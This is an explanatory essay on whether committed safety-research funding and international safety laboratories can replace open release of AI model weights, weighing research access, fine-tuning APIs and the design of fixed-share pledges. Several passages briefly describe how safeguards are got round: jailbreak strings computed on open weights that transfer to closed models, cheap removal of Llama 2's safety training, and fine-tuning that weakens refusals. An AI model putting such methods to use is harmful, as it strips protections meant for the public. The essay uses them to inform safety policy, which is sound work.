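# Committed Safety-Research Funding and International Safety Research Organisations as Alternatives to Open AI Release

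## Open release, safety research and the 2023 proposals

Some companies publish their powerful AI models for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023 and the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their best models on their own servers and give customers remote access. AI safety researchers do much of their work on published models, so anyone who asks companies to hold back the most dangerous ones has to explain how that work would continue. Part of the answer might be for developers to commit a fixed share of their profits, staff time or computing power to safety research, and for states and companies to found international organisations to carry it out. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out both ideas in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, and also argue that some models should stay closed,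 at least at first.

### What open release means

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does its task well, and afterwards they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, run and study models. Running a trained model takes far less. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while someone who receives the weights without paying for that training can run the model on rented hardware for about $4 an hour.

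Open release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Many people call these models "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact, because open-source software traditionally comes with everything needed to rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Licences differ too, but they do little for safety. Criminals ignore them, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for military purposes in China although the licence forbade it.

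A user who has a model's weights can run it privately, study its inner workings and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to change its behaviour. This is as useful to someone who wants to remove the safeguards as it is to a hospital or a university. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter that a user could remove by deleting a single line of code. Fine-tuning can also restore dangerous abilities that the developer had trained out of the model before release.

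Open weights can even help people attack closed models. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute odd strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests, and the strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

An open release can't be taken back, because people copy the model and pass it on, and a developer that discovers a flaw can't fix those copies itself. With a closed model, the developer fixes the version on its own servers and every user gets the fix at once, whereas users of an open model each have to choose to install it. Seger and colleagues point out that they may have little incentive to do so. An ordinary software update improves the product for the user, but a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, such as producing a certain kind of image, so the people who most need to install the update have the least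 reason to.

Structured access is a middle option between publishing a model and keeping it closed. Chosen outsiders can study or modify the model under the developer's control, but the weights are not published. The usual tool is an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, and the developer can then inspect the training data that users submit. A "research API" would give vetted researchers more freedom than ordinary customers have. Gated download, in which the developer gives the weights to selected people, is controlled access only in a loose sense. Meta tried it with the first LLaMA model, approving researchers case by case, and the weights leaked to the public a week later.

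### What safety researchers do, and what access they need

Safety research aims to understand, prevent or detect harmful behaviour and misuse of AI systems, while capability research aims to make the systems able to do more. Keeping a model closed hinders some kinds of safety research much more than others.

Evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested it for dangerous capabilities. The testers mostly did red-teaming, which means they tried to provoke the model into harmful or deceptive behaviour. This required only sending prompts and reading replies, which an API allows.

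In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on catastrophic risks from AI, the paper's lead author, Elizabeth Seger, discussed attacks that Filan's colleagues had found on KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go. The attacking programs play badly, but in ways that cause KataGo to lose. The researchers could in principle have found these attacks through an API, because they only needed to play against KataGo. In practice they needed a huge number of games, which are much easier to run on one's own machine than by sending every move across the internet. Some evaluations also require more than queries, because certain dangerous behaviours appear only after someone has fine-tuned the model.

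Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their users intend and in keeping with human values. This work usually requires fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues describe a study of how well safety training lasts, which found that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the damage. To run an experiment like this, a researcher has to train the model further and compare its behaviour before and after. A fine-tuning API can partly support that, but outsiders often don't know exactly what they are working on. One research team wanted to measure the effect of training a model to follow instructions by comparing two OpenAI model families, GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The team dropped the comparison because they could not find out whether that training was the only difference between the two.

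Interpretability researchers study a model's internals to work out how it produces its answers. For example, a researcher might give a model a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones, and record its activations, the numbers that flow through the network while it works. If a pattern appears only when the model is about to refuse, the researcher deletes it partway through the computation and checks whether the model still refuses. An API that returns only text doesn't allow this, because the researcher must be able to read and change the internals. Seger and colleagues accept that this requires full or nearly full access. More limited access may still help with some research. Filan reported that colleagues would find it useful to see just the activations from a model's final layer, which a developer could supply without sharing the weights.

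Researchers outside the large companies sometimes lack compute as well as access. They may be unable to run the biggest models even when they can download them, and some behaviours show up reliably only in those models. Open release does not help these researchers much unless someone pays for the compute.

### The case for holding some models back

Seger and colleagues, a group of more than twenty writers led from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, held that open-sourcing had so far brought large net benefits for software and for most AI. Their warning was about "highly capable foundation models", general-purpose systems that perform a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better. They argued that some of these might soon help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet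 this dangerous, but advised developers to assume that the next generation could be.

The worry about cyber misuse has since become concrete. In an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

Historically, publishing software code and its flaws has tended to help the people fixing the flaws more than the people exploiting them, which gives defenders of openness a good reply. Seger and colleagues think this will probably not carry over to the most capable AI models. A software bug is usually easy to locate, and a patch removes it completely and reaches users through automatic updates. A harmful tendency in a large model may have no identifiable source, and fixes tend to be partial and to spread poorly for the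 reasons given above. They rightly call this conclusion tentative, since the balance differs from model to model and defences can improve.

Filan raised a harder version of the reply: if everyone has a strong model, everyone also has a strong tool for dealing with harm from other people's models. Seger disliked the arms race this implies and preferred to prevent misuse, but admitted to not answering the question very well, and the gap in the argument remains.

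The qualifier "at least not initially" is important to the paper's argument, because a model that is too dangerous to publish today may be safe to publish later, once defences have improved enough. One way to find out is staged release, in which the developer offers successively larger versions through an API and monitors how people use them. If the developer has to keep adding filters between stages to stop abuse, that is a strong sign that the weights should not be published, because users of an open copy would remove the filters.

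After arguing for restraint, Seger and colleagues considered other ways to get the outside scrutiny of models, faster progress and wider distribution of control over AI that openness provides. They suggested that scrutiny could come from independent auditors, professional red teams and "safety bounties", cash rewards for members of the public who report new failures. There was little evidence for bounties even then. An early OpenAI trial drew more than 1,500 submissions, but OpenAI said they seemed to reveal little that its own testers had missed. Seger and colleagues suggested spreading control through citizens' assemblies, democratically chosen oversight boards and regulation. To speed up progress, specifically in safety, they suggested funding and international institutions.

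### Rewards, fixed shares and international laboratories

The proposals appear in a short box headed "Strategies for driving safety progress alongside model sharing". It contains three.

The first is a set of prizes, worth millions or even billions of dollars, for major breakthroughs in safety, for example in interpretability. The stated aim is to make safety research financially attractive, because capability research makes people rich and safety research generally doesn't.

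Seger and colleagues also propose that the leading AI laboratories agree among themselves to commit a fixed percentage of their profits or research hours to safety projects. They argue that such an agreement would reduce the incentive to cut corners on safety and help correct the large mismatch between what the big laboratories spend on capability and what they spend on safety. The first argument depends on the commitment being shared, because a laboratory that diverts staff to safety on its own may fear falling behind its rivals. The proposal is only two sentences long and does not specify a percentage or define a safety project, so almost all the details of how it would work remain to be settled.

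The last proposal, which the authors place in the long term, is international collaboration on safety research, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor. They expect it to bring significant resources to the field, let leading nations share findings openly but securely, and spread the financial and opportunity costs among the participants.

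Of the three proposals, the box mentions dangers only for the shared laboratory. The laboratory could spread dual-use technology, which can be used for harm as readily as for protection, and it could give companies an excuse to do less safety research of their own. The box proposes restricted membership and strong information security to address the first danger, and joint appointments or advisory posts for the companies' own safety researchers to address the second. A fixed share carries a similar risk that the box doesn't mention, since a company could just as easily treat it as a ceiling.

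The paper gives two answers to whether these proposals are substitutes for open release. A table summarising the discussion of progress lists the percentage commitment and the prizes under "alternative methods", alongside research APIs and gated downloads. The box a few pages later introduces the same ideas by saying that they "are not alternatives to model sharing, but are worthwhile considerations". The two answers are consistent if "alternative" refers to other routes to safety progress in the table and to other ways of giving people a model in the box. A company that doubles its safety staff may well produce more safety research, but that doesn't help a university group that wants to look inside the company's model.

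The disclaimer is the more reliable guide to the authors' intent. None of their five closing recommendations mentions funding commitments or international laboratories, and in the interview with Filan, Seger again listed both as "proactive activities" to pursue in addition to other ways of sharing models. Seger also said in the interview that safety research could get "the vast majority" of the benefits of open release by other means, but that is a much stronger claim and needs its own argument.

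How much a developer achieves by keeping its weights private depends on how soon somebody else publishes an equally good model, which at the end of 2026 takes a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of the best open models. On 3 December, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The gap is wider in hacking, where open release worries people most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in the summer of 2026 that the best open model trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured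 a lag of six to seven months for a newer open model. All of these figures compare open models with closed models that the public or outside testers can use, so the true lead is longer if a laboratory has a better model that it has not released.

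## Whether funding and institutions can replace open release

Suppose a developer keeps the weights of its best model private and, to make up for it, pays generously into safety research or helps to found an international laboratory. Safety research loses little by this exchange if four things are true:

1. A main safety benefit of open release is that people outside the company can study the model.
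2. These outsiders lack money, compute and talent as well as access.
3. Committed funding and shared institutions can supply what they lack.
4. Funding and institutions can do so without putting the model in the hands of attackers.

Outside researchers lack the model weights, among other things, and funding can't provide those unless the developer agrees to share them. The argument that funding can replace open release is therefore weakest where it assumes that money supplies what outsiders lack.

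### How much research relies on open weights

Researchers use open models a lot. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) listed every model used in 74,029 papers from the main archive of research on language technology. Of the papers published since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight model and 47.8% used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so some used both. Open models are also common outside computer science. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles from all fields and found 157,446 that used language models. In the first half of 2026, 87.2% of the papers that used several model families included an open-weight one, compared with 44.0% of the papers that used a single family, which are more often applied work.

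Many of those researchers could have done the same work by prompting a closed model. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, looked for the ones who couldn't. They went through about 550 papers that named an open model in the title or abstract, and found 258 that used it in a way that required the weights. Some 67% of these fine-tuned the model and 27% examined its internals. For comparison they collected 129 papers that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3. Every one of those prompted the model, and none fine-tuned it. To find any research that fine-tuned a closed model, Miller and colleagues had to search for it specially, and they found eight papers. (The 67% and 27% are shares of papers chosen because they needed weights, so they don't reveal how much of all research needs them.)

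None of these counts covers safety research alone. The closest is in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025), which reports more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used descendants of Meta's LLaMA for red-teaming, interpretability or defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The mix of topics in safety papers allows a rough estimate of the share that needs more than an ordinary API. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models grew from 18% to 60%. Most interpretability research needs a model's internals. In the larger group, a red-teamer may need only prompts, but someone designing a safeguard usually has to train the model. A third of safety papers is therefore a plausible guess, and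 it may well be too low.

So the opening premise, that outside study is "a main" benefit of openness, is sound, but defenders of openness also have other benefits in mind.

### What money can fix

Open models are free to download but cost money to run, and the usage figures reflect this. The median open model in Dong and colleagues' papers has only 8 billion parameters (individual weights), small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Use of models above 70 billion parameters is more uneven across institutions. Their Gini index in 2026 was 0.90, against about 0.82 for models of 10 billion or less, on a scale where 0 means every institution has an equal share and 1 means one institution has everything. Countries where open-weight models appear in ten percentage points more of the papers have 20–33% higher GDP per person. Use of closed models, which users don't need their own hardware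 to run, has the weakest link with wealth.

Seger and colleagues add that most AI talent works in well-paid jobs at the leading laboratories. A grant can help attract these people, and it can certainly pay for rented processors. How much the grant achieves depends on whether the research needs a very large model.

Much safety research doesn't need the largest models. A researcher can use a model that fits on one processor or a small cluster to invent a technique, debug it and show that a phenomenon exists. Miller and colleagues describe a team in Singapore that made Llama 2 and Mistral models better at resisting jailbreaks by locating and editing several "safety layers" inside them. Some of the tools that researchers built on LLaMA were later used in closed frontier models, according to the "analog" proposal, which would oblige the leading laboratories to publish small open models for this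 kind of work. Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that access to the largest models wouldn't help interpretability research much, because its techniques were still too demanding to run on them. That argument is weaker now that the frontier laboratories do such research on their own models.

Other questions concern a particular large model, or an ability that only large models have, and for these a small stand-in can mislead. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well one model can stand in for another. They gave eleven models 3,270 reading passages, each with a yes-or-no question, and recorded how strongly each model leaned towards one answer. Then they deleted one sentence at a time and measured how far the leaning shifted, to see how much the model relied on that sentence. An open model's leanings typically explained about 67% of the variation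 in a closed model's leanings, but for the effects of deleting sentences, the figure was only about 40%. The models often agreed on the answer while relying on different parts of the text.

Even the 67% is inflated. For one pair, a small Llama 3 model and GPT-4o, the figure was 66% overall but fell to 42% and 35% when Chlenski and colleagues separated questions whose correct answer was yes from those whose correct answer was no. Much of the agreement came from both models knowing the answer.

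The internal measurements were more troubling. Attention patterns, which record how much weight a model gives to each part of a text, looked nearly identical across the open models but predicted almost nothing about which sentences mattered. A team that compared only attention would conclude that its stand-in was excellent. The experiment used short classification tasks and had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't reveal the probabilities behind their answers. Still, it gives good reason not to assume that a finding from a small open model holds for a large closed one, even though methods often carry over.

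### What money can't fix

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several levels of access. "Black-box" access lets an outsider send prompts and read the output. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the internals, and "white-box" access adds the full activations, weights and architecture. Some studies also need material outside the model, such as training data, source code or logs. In practice outsiders mostly get black-box access, and only if the developer grants it.

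Whether a closed model is adequate depends on the research question. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) assess common types of research in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They find a closed model sufficient for proving that something is possible, because this takes only one example. For evaluating a model or comparing it with others, they judge a closed model adequate "only in principle". The developer may change it between runs, and it comes with hidden instructions, filters and extra tools, so an outsider can't tell which part produced the behaviour. They judge closed models inadequate for research on internal mechanisms. Even open weights are adequate for this only "sometimes", since some questions also require the training data.

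A grant doesn't change any of those answers. A shared laboratory has the same problem unless it trains large models itself or its members can require companies to hand over theirs.

The fine-tuning APIs that some companies sell can partly replace open release. Miller and colleagues examined OpenAI's API as of June 2025. A customer could upload up to 512 megabytes of data, choose among three training methods, adjust a few settings and watch a few summary numbers during training. The customer couldn't see what changed inside the model or try a new training technique. OpenAI halved the data limit from one gigabyte during the study.

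OpenAI has since decided to close its fine-tuning service. On 22 April 2026, a reply in a thread on the company's developer forum, *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), told a customer that fine-tuning was "not being removed", although the GPT-5 models weren't on the list of those that customers could fine-tune. On 7 May, OpenAI notified developers of changes to availability. A user in another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quoted an email in which the company announced that it was winding the platform down. Existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and after that nobody can. OpenAI may have good commercial reasons for this, but a research programme built on the fine-tuning API will end when the service does, even if the programme is well funded.

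Structured access designed for research could do better, though each form has its own weaknesses. A research API might expose activations and accept custom training code while the weights stay on the developer's servers, but someone has to build and maintain it, and researchers can do only what its designers anticipated. A gated download gives recipients the full model, but one leak could turn it into an open release. Seger and colleagues suggest vetting recipients as banks vet customers and putting a unique fingerprint in each copy. The fingerprint would help trace a leak but wouldn't undo it. Researchers working in a secure computing environment or at the company's offices can study the model in depth with less risk of a leak, though probably only a few at a time.

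Outside researchers still have very little deep access to closed models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that researchers have found white-box access most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour in open models, but that no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model by January 2026. In November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

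### An example: does a safety behaviour survive fine-tuning?

A university team might want to know whether a model still refuses dangerous requests after harmless fine-tuning. The team would measure how often the model refuses a fixed list of such requests, train it further on, say, ordinary customer-service conversations, and measure again. If the model refused less often, the team would look inside it for the cause and try a remedy, perhaps leaving certain layers unchanged during training. It would then publish enough detail for others to repeat the experiment.

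If the developer has published the weights, the team can do all of this, and it needn't be expensive. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes researchers who stripped the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of compute. A far larger model would cost more to run, and a grant would help considerably with that.

Now suppose that the developer keeps the weights and gives the team a grant. The team can prompt the model and complete the first measurement thoroughly, but it can't take the next step. In theory it could train a comparable model, which Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 would cost $10–100 million, but it would then be studying a different model. More realistically, it would spend the grant studying an open model from another company. That may be good research, but it depends on the kind of release that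 the grant was supposed to replace.

The team gets much further with a grant and a fine-tuning API. Miller and colleagues describe a real experiment of this kind on Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples designed to do damage weakened the models' refusals, and so did fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of about 50,000 examples. The API was enough to discover the problem in a closed model, but the researchers would have needed deeper access to find its cause and test a remedy.

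| Step | Published weights | Grant alone | Grant plus structured access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune and measure again | Yes, by any method | No | Yes, within the interface's limits |
| Find the cause inside the model | Yes | No | Only if the developer exposes the internals |
| Test a remedy | Yes | No | Only if the developer allows custom training |
| Let others repeat the work | Yes, from the same files | Only the first measurement, while the version lasts | Only while the version and the interface last |
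| Pay for staff and compute | No | Yes | Yes |

A developer that offers funding instead of releasing its model's weights should therefore expect to be asked first what researchers will be able to do with the model, and only then how much money it is offering.

### What restraint achieves when others publish

The model access that makes a grant useful also brings back some of the danger of open release. Meta's first LLaMA leaked from a gated download. According to the accessibility paper, researchers have also removed a closed model's safety training through its own fine-tuning API, although doing this is far cheaper when the weights are public. A developer that runs an API can at least ban the user and change the rules. The premise about attackers therefore holds in a weaker form, in which structured access exposes a model to some misuse, but much less than publication does.

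Other developers are a bigger problem for this alternative because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely release a model with minimal evaluation even if another considers it too dangerous to publish. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that people should judge open release by its "marginal" risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. By that standard, a company whose model is no better than the best open one prevents very little by keeping it closed. A company at the frontier gains a delay of some months, going by the 2026 measurements of how far open models lag.

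A delay of months can be useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. It is less useful where no quick repair exists, such as when a model helps someone make a pathogen.

The same rival models also reduce what researchers lose when a company withholds its own, because they still have something to study. Researchers are already using these alternatives. Dunivin found that, among papers that use several model families, the share using Meta's Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026, while the share using Alibaba's Qwen reached 62.1%. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable". If one American company closes its models, a university group can download Qwen and continue its work, though Chlenski and colleagues' experiment suggests reservations about such stand-ins.

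This makes the substitution argument look stronger than it is. If one company declines to release a model openly, it prevents little harm, and researchers lose little because they can use other developers' open models. If every developer did the same, they would prevent far more harm, but researchers would lose those other models too. Nearly all outside research on the most capable systems would then depend on funding and structured access, which are currently nowhere near able to support it.

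Committed funding could also make open release safer. Companies have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for open models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). One goal in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is "tamper resistant" models, whose safeguards are hard to remove by fine-tuning. If a safety fund paid to develop such safeguards and they worked, they would weaken one of the main reasons for keeping weights private.

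### What defenders of openness would still miss

Defenders of open release value it for more than subsidising research. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, presents openness as a benefit to safety and argues that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. The safety of a hospital's chatbot, for example, may depend on the filters, records and staff around the model, which the hospital knows better than the developer does. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for a wide pool of evaluators. Open release lets civil society groups, regulators and companies that build on the model check whether it behaves as its developer claims, and it lets researchers with few resources build on existing work.

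The strongest argument for open release is that nobody needs permission to study the model. A grant committee or an access board must decide in advance whom to admit, and the person who finds the next serious flaw may be someone it would never have chosen. Supporters of structured access can reply that boards can admit more people, and that attackers don't need permission to use an open model either. Both points are fair, but they only narrow the difference in who can examine a model.

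Independence from the developer is hard to preserve. Seger and colleagues warn of "independence by permissions", where academics do good and honest work but can ask only the questions their access allows. They may not know what to request, because the company has little reason to reveal everything it suspects about its own model. Seger and colleagues would let a body representing several interests allocate access. That should reduce favouritism, though the developer would still know far more about the model than the body does. If companies spend the committed share internally, a larger safety budget may not lead to more published research. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes companies keeping more of their findings internal. Outside grants bring the separate problem of control by funders.

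The most obvious problem with relying on closed models is that results become harder to reproduce. Of the papers Dong and colleagues identified as using closed models, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its provider had marked for retirement by June 2026, and 34.3% relied on at least one that the provider had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, none of the closed models used were still available. Models also change while they are available. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% over three months in 2023.

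Unusually, money could fix much of this problem. Providers retire old models partly because keeping them all available is expensive. If a funding commitment paid to keep fixed versions running for years, other researchers could repeat much of the research done on closed models. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that offered this. Open weights don't fully solve the problem either, as the open-weight framework acknowledges, because nobody can repeat the training without the data and code.

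Local adaptation depends more directly on access to the weights. Miller and colleagues describe researchers who trained GPT-2 further on a large body of Spanish text, and others who extended Llama 2 with Chinese text. Such training uses far more data than OpenAI's API accepted and changes most or all of the model's parameters. A company could do this training on request, but it would then choose which languages and professions deserve the effort. Privacy also matters, since a hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to a developer's servers.

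The remaining issue is control over AI itself. The Singapore Consensus credits open models with distributing power and reducing single points of failure, and warns that closed models could concentrate power. Seger and colleagues are more skeptical. They expect frontier development to stay with the few companies that can afford it, and they note that publishing a model can increase its maker's influence, because the maker can easily add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire the people who made them. Dunivin's figures give some support to this. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, half of those that chose an open model used Alibaba's Qwen. People who rely on Alibaba for new models are still dependent on it, but less so than people who rely on an API are on its provider, because Alibaba can stop publishing models but can't take back the copies people already have.

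## What a fixed share for safety means and how large it should be

Seger and colleagues proposed that laboratories commit a fixed percentage to safety, but gave neither the percentage nor the terms. A fixed-share commitment is a promise to spend at least a stated fraction of some resource on safety research. Whoever drafts one must choose the base (the quantity the fraction applies to), the fraction, the period over which the company must spend the money, and the work that counts as safety research. The other three choices can easily matter more than the fraction. For example, a company that promises half its profits owes nothing if it makes a loss.

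Whether outsiders benefit also depends on how safety research is defined. If the definition covers only work by the company's own staff, the company can keep its promise in full without paying for any outside access to its models.

### Choosing the base

Suppose a laboratory has revenue of $10 billion this year and spends $14 billion, including $8 billion on research. It has pledged 10% to safety. It owes nothing if the pledge is a share of profit, $1 billion if it is a share of revenue, and $800 million if it is a share of the research budget. Next year revenue triples to $30 billion and spending rises to $32 billion, including $20 billion on research. The laboratory still owes nothing under the profit pledge, but it now owes $3 billion under the revenue pledge or $2 billion under the research pledge.

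Profit is a bad base for the share because it is often negative in an industry that is investing this heavily, and because every extra dollar a profitable company spends on capability research lowers its profit and therefore what it owes for safety. Revenue is harder to shrink, but a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a dangerous model before it sells anything. A share of the research budget directly addresses the imbalance between capability and safety spending that worried Seger and colleagues. Its weakness is that a company may be able to record a large training run as product development or infrastructure.

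Staff hours and compute directly measure what goes into the research. Staff hours achieve little if the researchers can't get processors. Anthropic has pointed out, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute is a poor guide to total effort. A company could also meet a compute pledge with a handful of people running very large experiments. A pledge that sets a minimum for both hours and compute would be harder to meet with a token effort.

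With equity, the company hands over an asset once instead of paying every year. A safety fund that owns 2% of a loss-making but highly valued company can sell shares and spend the money immediately, if it finds a buyer. If the company later issues 25% more shares, the fund's stake falls to 1.6%, although it may still be worth more than before. But the fund gets richer when the company does well, which gives its trustees a reason to avoid research that might embarrass the company.

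| Base | If the company loses money | If the company grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | It owes nothing | It owes nothing until profits catch up with investment |
| Revenue | It owes money that it may have to raise from investors | The payment grows with sales |
| Research budget | It owes the full share | The payment grows with research spending |
| Staff hours | It owes the full share | The pledge grows with hiring, usually more slowly than compute |
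| Compute | It owes the full share | The pledge grows quickly, but only if the base is each year's compute |
| Equity | The stake has value if investors expect later profits | The stake gains value, though new shares dilute it |

### One promise, three sizes

How a pledge defines the period it covers can change its value by a factor of forty. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute this year and the amount triples every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700, which makes 4,000 over four years. A pledge of 20% of all that compute would amount to 800 units. Now suppose the laboratory pledges "20% of compute secured to date over four years", which is close to how Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes a pledge that OpenAI made in 2023. The words "to date" fix the base at 100 units, and 20% of that is 20 units, but they don't settle whether the laboratory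 owes this amount once or every year.

| Reading | Safety compute in each of the four years | Total | Share of all 4,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units spread over the period | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 800 | 20% |

By the fourth year, 5 units is less than 0.2% of the laboratory's compute. Tripling each year is a reasonable assumption. Gan's baseline is faster, with compute doubling every six months, which is about how fast Anthropic's spending on compute grew between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that pace, the smallest reading comes to 0.24% of the four-year total.

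"Secured" is also ambiguous. Gan notes that one frontier laboratory buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts, well before it uses the machines. If the laboratory in the example had already signed for the second year's 300 units, its base would be 400, and a single payment of 20% would be 80 units rather than 20.

With a fixed quantity, the research team knows what it will get, and the company doesn't commit a fifth of machines it hasn't paid for yet. But a company that means a fixed quantity should state the quantity, because most readers will take "20%" to mean a fifth of everything. It should also state a minimum for each year, because otherwise it could leave the whole amount until the last few months.

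### One third or one quarter

The most prominent proposal, made by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in *Science* in 2024, is that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, made a similar call in a 2023 statement from Ditchley Park in England. Bengio and his colleagues list loss of human control over AI among the extreme risks and warn that safety research is lagging. This is a good reason to spend a lot more than companies do now. Anthropic, for comparison, estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. But the risks and the lag in research would justify a fifth or a half about as well as a third. Including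 "ethical use" also widens the category, since a company could plausibly count work on privacy or bias.

In a newer proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, LessWrong forum contributor ptd (2026) wants companies to give a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general model ability, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of the attack ptd uses as a benchmark, scored 169. ptd tries to derive the 25% from nuclear power, citing sources that give 20–30% as a lower bound for safety's share of a plant's capital cost.

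The trigger also comes from a nuclear comparison. Chernobyl caused about $700 billion in damage, and the worst AI attack so far, on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026, caused perhaps $3–6 billion. Chernobyl was roughly 120 to 230 times as costly, which is about seven or eight doublings. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, so adding these doublings to 169 gives a score between 203 and 208.

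The comparison with nuclear power is less useful because it covers different kinds of spending. A nuclear plant's safety budget pays for containment buildings, backup pumps and other equipment whose purpose engineers understand. The AI counterpart is the filters and monitors that a company runs around a finished model, but ptd's proposal covers safety more broadly, and advocates of a fixed share mostly want research into unsolved problems. The nuclear percentage also isn't fixed in advance. Engineers and regulators decide what a safe plant needs, and the percentage follows from what that costs.

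The case for the trigger is even weaker. The assumed doubling is based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which may not rise in step with the damage it can do, and ptd calls the conversion heavily simplified and inaccurate. Waiting until AI could do as much harm as Chernobyl would also be late, since nuclear engineers build the containment before they load the fuel. The proposal is useful in tying the commitment to a capability level, so that it takes effect sooner if progress speeds up. ptd doesn't think 25% is enough either, but defends it as a figure companies might accept and governments could build on.

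Another approach is to cap capability research rather than fix a share for safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of a laboratory that puts 64% of its compute into capability research and 4% into other research, which includes safety. Under their plan, capability research falls to 19%, other research rises to 11%, and most of the rest goes to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research.

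The same example shows how much the base matters when comparing these targets. Before the change, all research takes 68% of the laboratory's compute, so one third of research compute is about 23% of the total, slightly less than ptd's 25%. After the change, research takes only 30%, and one third of that is 10%. If the 11% for other research all went to safety, the laboratory would meet the one-third target but fall far short of a quarter of its total compute.

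### Why companies underspend, and what a quota does about it

Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and would save each of three equal laboratories $6 million in accidents and lost business. A laboratory that paid for the project alone would lose $4 million, so none of them does it, although the three together would gain $8 million. The laboratory that paid couldn't easily charge its rivals, because anyone can copy a published method, and if it kept the method secret, the other two laboratories' models would stay as unsafe as before. Much of the damage from a serious accident would also fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and no laboratory includes those losses in its $6 million.

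This supports Seger and colleagues' case for a shared promise, though the case weakens if a fourth laboratory stays out.

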